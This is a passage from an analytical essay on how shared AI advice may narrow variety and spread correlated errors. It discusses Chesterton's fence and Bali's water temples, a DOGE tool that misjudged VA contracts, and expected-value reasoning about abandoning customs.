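*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; a different Kleinberg) proves that firms acting in their own interest will together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this result "rather reassuring", though half is still a large worst-case loss, and the guarantee weakens if the sources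 share a systematic bias.

If every village consults the same model, a good cooking method may go untried because the model ranks it last. Firms can overlook a good candidate in the same way, but the hiring result doesn't apply directly to villages, because they don't compete for a method as firms compete for a candidate.

### How similar the answers are

All this matters less if models give varied answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests based on those of real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and used the lists to score the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 as the maximum.

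When a model answered the same request more than once, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same motto, word for word.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Comparing time to a river is a different idea from comparing it to a thief, but pairs like this typically score about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them score above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

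Neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, but people might often give the same answer, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small online pilot but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

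### How often models make the same mistake

For the 100 villages, shared mistakes matter more than shared style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

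A person who consults several models to be safe gets less protection than she expects, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting, and people may fall for them too. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since weaker models also had a vote. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't have known which one to believe.

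*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1.3. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

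The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are. Two forecasters who each give an event a 50 per cent chance will both be off by 50 percentage points in the same direction, whatever happens, so some correlation between errors is unavoidable on uncertain questions. Spiro also took the human figures from earlier research instead of calculating them for these questions.

### Whether people's own ideas narrow

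If the models share mistakes, people who consult them may make the same mistakes. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open on Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were moving towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, a 10-point gap between a model's forecast and the community's was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the model, with a plausible range from 0.3 points away to 0.7 towards.

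This is weak evidence that models have no influence. The later forecasts may have been made as little as two months after ChatGPT's release, and the Metaculus community was much more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to copy them. Before ChatGPT, the community had also tended to make mistakes on the same topics as the models. The comparison is rough because it covers only five topics, but it fits the idea that models learned some of these mistakes from people.

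The evidence is stronger for creative work. *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) cites an experiment in which stories written with AI help got high ratings but resembled one another more than stories written without it. In another, people who had brainstormed with ChatGPT later produced fewer and more similar ideas on their own. The participants weren't choosing methods that could make them ill, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about practical advice.

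### Why a habit that slows progress can spread

Individuals may gain from an AI that makes everyone's work more alike. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how, using Henrich's 2004 model of cumulative culture. In that model, every learner copies the most skilled person available. Most end up less skilled than the person they copied, but a few end up more skilled by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

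Progress therefore depends on two quantities: *α*, how far a typical learner falls short, and *β*, how widely the results are spread. With *N* learners, the best of them improves on the previous best by an average of

*β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*.

Zhong and colleagues compare using AI as a complement, where a person asks for suggestions but does the work herself, with using it as a substitute, where the AI produces most of the result. In their main comparison, using AI as a complement reduces *α* by 20 per cent and *β* by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute halves both. The table shows the implied results for 1,000 learners when *α* is 5 and *β* is 1, measured relative to the skill of the person they copied.

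| | No AI | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner | −4.4 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| Best learner | +2.5 | +3.1 | +1.2 |

The average learner does best by using AI as a substitute, so other people copy that approach. But if everyone uses AI that way, the best skill in the population grows half as fast as it would without AI. In one simulation, the population that used AI as a complement overtook the one that used it as a substitute after 18 generations. However, when both kinds of user lived in the same population, substitute use became dominant, because those users could also copy the best work others had produced.

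Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. When people picked up habits of AI use from their own group 85 per cent of the time, the complement eventually spread through all three groups, because the group using it became more skilled. Without boundaries between the groups, the substitute took over. In runs with different assumptions about AI, the complement spread only if people learned from their own group more than about 90 per cent of the time.

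This is the same mechanism as cultural group selection, and it has the same weakness. Groups have to stay separate long enough for their differences to show, but people everywhere can use the same chatbots and see online how others use them. Zhong and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that AI narrows the spread of results. They accept that Henrich's model has been cited far more than tested, and that AI might speed up each round of learning enough to make up for the lost variety.

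The model doesn't support giving up AI, since the complement beats no AI on both measures in the table. The model also assumes that skills can keep improving. In a task with a known best answer, such as boiling beans, people lose little when everyone does the same thing.

### Losing variety within fields, gaining it between them

Ghafouri accepts that AI makes work within a field more alike. On Ghafouri's account, training favours likely and well-rated text, a few companies deliver it to millions of users, and people accept it because checking takes effort.

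But he thinks language models can also help connect different fields. Specialists in each field use their own vocabulary, which makes it hard for outsiders to use their ideas, and a model can put those ideas into a common language. He imagines a city planner who asks a model to explain fungal networks as if they were a transit system. She learns about backup routes and local information sharing, and can apply both to her city. So variety could fall among planners and among biologists while the number of connections between the two fields grows.

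Ghafouri expects this gain only if people select, question and adapt what the model gives them. Someone who accepts the first draft adds to the uniformity. He proposes that chatbots offer three answers instead of one, including one that challenges the question, and that firms reward staff for unusual ideas as well as quick reports. In support, he cites experiments in which ideas passed along a chain became less novel when only AI handled them, but more novel when people and AI worked on them together.

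Ghafouri's overall theory is still untested, and its equation for the net effect adds gains and losses that nobody has measured. The planner's idea is also an untested combination, and it would help other cities only if planners tried different ideas and could see which ones worked. Ghafouri explains well how AI might create more variants but says less about how people would find the harmful ones.

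### Where variety could come from

Customs also make people alike. Everyone in a village may prepare cassava the same way, and Hanson argues that cultures around the world were merging long before chatbots. But peoples with different customs could still learn from one another, as the Polar Inuit relearned kayak-building from other Inuit. A model that gave every group the same advice would remove this source of help.

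Uniform advice is easier to correct than custom. Once someone discovers that the method in the 100 villages is harmful, the company can correct its advice to all of them at once, while a better custom may take many generations to spread. Uniform advice is therefore most dangerous when nobody has identified the harm it causes.

Users can try to get more varied answers by changing what they ask. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, such as asking the model to avoid clichés. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. A villager who mentions her budget and climate will get an answer that looks personal, but it may still recommend the same method as her neighbour's.

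Consulting different companies' models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. Suppose half the villages follow one model and half another, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of recommending a harmful method. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are wrong and an 18 per cent chance that only one is, which leaves healthy villages to copy. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, as in Spiro's forecasts, the chance that both are wrong rises to about 8 per cent and the chance that only one is falls to about 4 per cent. Everyone would then fall ill in about two thirds of the cases where anyone did.

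Accuracy can still matter more than variety. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms that used language models to rank job applicants hired the best people when each used a recent, accurate model from one of several companies, even though those models made similar mistakes. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all shared one model chosen at random. With a single shared model, applicants who found jobs liked them better on average, because the most popular applicants could choose among several offers. But in a simpler simulation, in which every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms' choices had been unrelated.

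AI can also suggest things that no group has tried, as AlphaGo did in Go, where every game showed whether a new move had worked. A model could suggest ten new ways of preserving food, each to a different group of ten villages, which might produce more variety than custom would. But the company that runs the model would be experimenting on its users, which would require their consent and 20 years of health records.

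## AI advice to abolish customs whose function is unknown

An AI model can advise people to stop doing things as well as to try new ones. Suppose a woman's family has always fasted one day a month, and she asks a chatbot whether the fast does any good. If it says the fast does nothing and she may as well eat, she has to decide whether to give up a custom she can't explain because of advice she can't check.

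### Chesterton's fence, Burke and Hayek

The best-known rule for such cases comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In a passage from *The Thing* (1929), which Muehlenberg (2022) reprints in *On Chesterton's Fence*, a reformer sees no use in a fence across a road and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away", and sends him off to think. Once he can say what the fence is for, the wiser reformer may let him destroy it.

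Chesterton asks only that reformers find out why a fence was put up before they remove it, though people often quote him as a reason to leave old things alone. Reformers who find out may conclude that the fence's purpose was bad, has become bad or no longer matters. Chesterton thought Joan of Arc was justified in not wearing a skirt because she knew why women wore them.

Chesterton's argument about the fence assumes that someone put it up, so there is a reason to find. That assumption holds for a law or a contract, but probably nobody designed the Tukanoan way of preparing manioc.

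Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician, had made a different case for caution in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". For Burke, long use counts in a custom's favour even if nobody can explain it. He was also less willing than Chesterton to let people abolish a custom once they had found the reason for it, because he thought habit guides people in emergencies, when there is no time to reason. He accepted change, but wanted people to repair old institutions bit by bit.

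The economist Friedrich Hayek went further in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He argued that many rules spread because the groups that followed them prospered, and that nobody may ever have had a reason for them. This is close to Henrich's argument. Hayek did not conclude that people should keep every rule. He valued customs that individuals could break if they accepted the consequences, because people who follow different rules side by side show which rules work better.

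An AI that searches old records could help a reformer pass Chesterton's test. It would be much less help with the customs Hayek had in mind, since nobody wrote down a purpose for them. To find out what such a custom does, a researcher has to compare people who follow it with people who don't.

### The water temples of Bali

Farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali have grown rice on irrigated terraces for at least a thousand years. Those who share a source of water form an association called a subak, and the heads of the subaks meet at water temples to agree when each group will flood, plant and rest its fields. Offerings and ceremonies accompany the whole cycle.

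In the early 1970s Indonesia needed more rice and adopted the Green Revolution's new seeds, fertilisers and pesticides. According to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 Boston Globe article, the provincial government made farmers give up the coordinated schedules, which Western specialists had dismissed as a "rice cult", and plant as often as they could.

Harvests improved at first after the change, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD, but a year or two later there were reports of "chaos in water scheduling" and exploding numbers of pests. Planners called this a coincidence and urged farmers to use more pesticide. Plant breeders supplied a rice that resisted one insect, the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it, and a fungus attacked its replacement. When farmers asked to go back to the temple schedules, officials scolded them for religious conservatism,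 according to *Balinese Water Temples Withstand the Tests of Time and Technology* in the US National Science Foundation's SBE Nuggets.

The American anthropologist Stephen Lansing was in Bali to study the history of the temples, but the farmers he interviewed were worried about their rice and wanted to talk about how the temples had once set the irrigation schedule. He tried to interest the Asian Development Bank, which was paying for new irrigation works, but got little attention until he and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model.

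The model covered 172 subaks along two rivers and calculated harvests from rainfall, the growth of the rice and the spread of pests. Lansing and Kremer compared seven ways of scheduling the planting. If all 172 subaks planted together, the pests starved while the fields were all empty, but everyone needed water at once. If each subak kept its own schedule, there was enough water, but pests moved from field to field and could eventually destroy the whole crop. The temples had divided the subaks into 14 groups, each with its own schedule, and this arrangement gave the best results in the model. The bank later admitted its mistake.

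Ludwig and Poliseli (2018), in *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, argue that the farmers understood how their schedules balanced water against pests and managed them accordingly. If so, the function was unknown only to the planners, who could have passed Chesterton's test by asking the farmers. The case would then support listening to people who follow a custom more than trusting customs that nobody understands.

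Some anthropologists doubt Lansing's account. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, accuses him of choosing sources that fit his theory and playing down the role of lords in managing irrigation. She also cites Andrew Vayda, who thinks Lansing ruled out other explanations for the pests too early. Vayda's objection is serious because the government had changed the seeds, chemicals and schedules together, and the pesticides also killed insects that eat the pests. Lansing and Kremer's model could change the schedule alone, but its results depend on what they assumed about pests.

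An AI that had correctly identified the calendar's function could still be wrong to recommend dropping the offerings. Even if the schedules worked, a reformer could reasonably ask whether the offerings were needed as well, because the ceremonies take up a great deal of families' time and money. But Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, suggest that the ceremonies help to stop upstream farmers from taking more than their share of water. They present this as a plausible account that still needs data.

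### Contracts and regulations in 2025

Software that lacked information about how an institution works has since advised a government on what to cut from it. In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, this work was assigned to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica (2025) obtained Lavingia's code and the list of contracts the code flagged. He had no experience in health care or government, and he wrote the first version of the code on his second day.

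The code used an older OpenAI model to judge whether each contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. The instructions told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that the VA's own staff could do. The model received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, and the instructions included nothing about how the VA works or which services the law requires.

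The AI tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices because an internet connection is several steps removed from treating a patient. It flagged another contract after failing to extract any details from it, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". That contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

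In another case the model's output described a service as essential for accurate medical records and billing, then flagged it as mere administrative support. The output had identified the service's function, but the instructions gave that function no weight. ProPublica also found that the instructions had been revised in response to past errors only when the model had flagged too few contracts, not when it had flagged too many.

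Lavingia admitted mistakes, said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output, and noted that VA staff reviewed the list. The VA says its employees review each contract several times before cancelling it. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. That doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations, and the VA has not said how many it influenced. Earlier that year, before the tool existed, staff had to defend some contracts in 255 characters or fewer, which leaves a reviewer little room to correct a bad recommendation.

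DOGE planned to do the same with federal regulations, on a much larger scale. According to the Washington Post, which Public Citizen's *WaPo* quotes, a July 2025 presentation described a tool that would examine about 200,000 regulations and find roughly 100,000 to eliminate. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* explains that the tool was to look for rules the law no longer required. But an agency may have a good reason for a rule that no law requires, so a tool could answer the legal question correctly and still recommend removing a useful rule.

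The housing department received a pitch for a related tool, SweetREX, which sorts rules into "keep, delete, or partial delete". FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* quotes instructions that make elimination "the default case" and call for written reasons from employees who disagree. This reverses Chesterton's rule, since the burden of giving a reason falls on the person who wants to keep a regulation rather than the person who wants to remove it.

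Officials would still make the final decision, and it is unclear whether the department repealed anything on the tool's advice. DOGE also wanted the AI to analyse public comments on proposed changes, and estimated that it could process 100,000 of them in 2.4 hours. The same software would then have recommended repeals and summarised the objections to them, even though those comments are one of the main ways an agency learns what an obscure rule does for people.

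These tools were poor, and current models can read an entire contract. Contracts and regulations should also be much easier to judge than customs, because someone wrote them for a purpose and is often still around to ask. So the cases mainly show how much the outcome depends on the question people ask an AI and on who has to justify what.

### When the reformer has the easier argument

A better AI might worsen a different problem, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Reasoned debate normally favours the side that is right, but on some questions the easy arguments support the wrong answer and only harder ones support the right answer. People who think about such a question a little move away from the truth, and return only after thinking about it a great deal.

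Alexander's patients include autistic people who stim, meaning they flap their hands or make other repeated movements. They usually can't say why, and it would be easy to argue them into admitting that stimming only puts other people off. He says psychiatrists who win this argument end up with patients who hate them and go elsewhere to stim. There are good explanations of how stimming helps, but most people who stim don't know them.

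Alexander's political example is Britain around 1900, when many leading intellectuals favoured socialism and its opponents appealed to king, country and tradition. The strong economic arguments against central planning came about 25 years later. He admits it is hard to tell whether the traditionalists were right by coincidence. They may well have been right by coincidence, since people also appealed to tradition to defend slavery and oppose votes for women.

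Chatbots are very good at making easy arguments. An AI out-argued the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, seemingly by making a great many factual claims. A woman who can say only that her family has always fasted has no answer to such claims. If she sounds tired of the fast, the chatbot is also likely to give her more reasons to stop.

An AI could also help a custom's defenders by putting their difficult argument into plain words. But it can make up a use for the custom, so a reformer could now pass Chesterton's test of stating a custom's use before abolishing it within a minute, without having learned anything. A proposed function deserves more weight if it predicts something that people can check, as the theory about Kantu bird omens predicts which farmers will use them.

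### What an unknown function can excuse

A weakness of the argument for caution is that it can defend any custom. For centuries many Chinese families broke and bound their daughters' feet, and a defender could always have said that so old a practice must do something for society that its critics had not understood. Nobody can prove that a custom has no hidden function, so if the mere possibility of one were enough reason to keep a custom, no harmful custom could ever be abolished.

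Caution about abolishing a custom is also easiest for people the custom doesn't harm. If it falls mainly on daughters or servants, the people with the power to change it have little reason to investigate its purpose, and those who suffer from it may not have the means. Requiring research before a custom can be abolished then favours the people who benefit from it. Chesterton wrote only that somebody had thought the fence would be a good thing "for somebody".

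Long survival doesn't show that a custom is right. Alexander points out that cultural evolution favours whatever spreads. Many cultures may have come to eat meat because it is nourishing, regardless of how much the animals suffered. He also passes on a reader's remark that questioning tradition is itself a tradition, about 500 years old and very successful.

An AI may also find functions that people have missed. Lansing and Kremer needed a computer to convince the bank, and a modern system could compare thousands of descriptions of customs with records of health and harvests. It could also find that a custom does harm. In the African villages where the usual way of preparing manioc raises its cyanide content, an AI would be right to advise people to abandon that method.

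### Working out whether to drop a custom

Suppose a village gives up 1 unit a year to keep a custom that has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a loss of 50 units a year and otherwise does nothing. Dropping the custom would save 1 unit a year but lose an average of 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 units, so the village should keep it even though it is probably useless. Dropping it makes sense only if the chance that it works is below 2 per cent. If the loss of 50 could happen only once, dropping the custom would lose an average of 2.5 units in total, and a village that expected to keep it for more than two and a half years would do better without it.

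The calculation also leaves out the chance that the custom does hidden harm. If there is a 3 per cent chance that it causes a loss of 50 units a year, the expected loss from keeping it is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 units a year, the same as from dropping it. The argument for caution therefore needs some reason to think that a hidden benefit is more likely than a hidden harm, such as a long history in which people with worse customs fared worse.

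If an AI looks for a function and finds none, that should lower the 5 per cent, but by how much depends on how good the search was. Let *d* be the chance that the AI would find the function if there were one. If it never invents functions, the chance that the custom works after a failed search is

0.05 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.05 × *d*).

If an AI that would find half of all hidden functions finds none in the custom, the chance that the custom has one falls to about 2.6 per cent, and the village should still keep it. The chance drops below 2 per cent only if *d*, the share of hidden functions the AI would find, is more than about 61 per cent. For the VA's contract with no details, *d* was practically zero, so the tool's failure to find a purpose was almost no evidence that the contract lacked one.

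A trial can reveal much more. Suppose five of the 100 villages that follow the custom drop it for a year while the rest keep it. If dropping a working custom causes visible harm within the year, everyone then knows whether the custom works. The table gives the average loss to all 100 villages over 20 years.

| What the villages do | Harm shows within a year | Harm shows only after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
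| All keep the custom | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| All drop it, and return to it if harm appears | 345 | 5,000 |
| Five drop it for a year, then all follow the result | 203 | 4,858 |

When harm from dropping the custom would appear quickly, the trial leads to about a tenth of the loss from keeping it. In the worst case, where the custom does work, the five trial villages lose 250 units in the first year, while dropping it everywhere would lose 5,000.

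When the harm is slow, the one-year trial is worse than no trial. The five villages look healthy whether or not the custom works, so all 100 drop it, and the losses build up unseen for 19 more years. By the formula for a failed search, a trial that finds no harm justifies dropping the custom only if it had at least a 61 per cent chance of finding the harm, and this trial had no chance of finding it.

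Continuing the trial for 20 years would cost 2,150 units, only 150 more than keeping the custom everywhere. After that, the villages would save 95 units a year on average, so the extra cost would be recovered in under two years. The trial would be hard to carry out because people in the five villages would have to accept a 5 per cent chance of a serious loss that may be impossible to undo. The other 95 villages would also have to keep practising the custom so that others could still learn it from them.

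A few villages may also be too small a unit to test. In Bali the benefit came from neighbours resting their fields together. If a single subak had tried continuous planting, its neighbours' empty fields might have kept the pests down, and it would probably have reported a better harvest. A fair trial would have needed a whole river valley and several years. Lansing and Kremer's model could compare seven schedules without risking any crops, but only because the farmers had already told Lansing that the schedules mattered.
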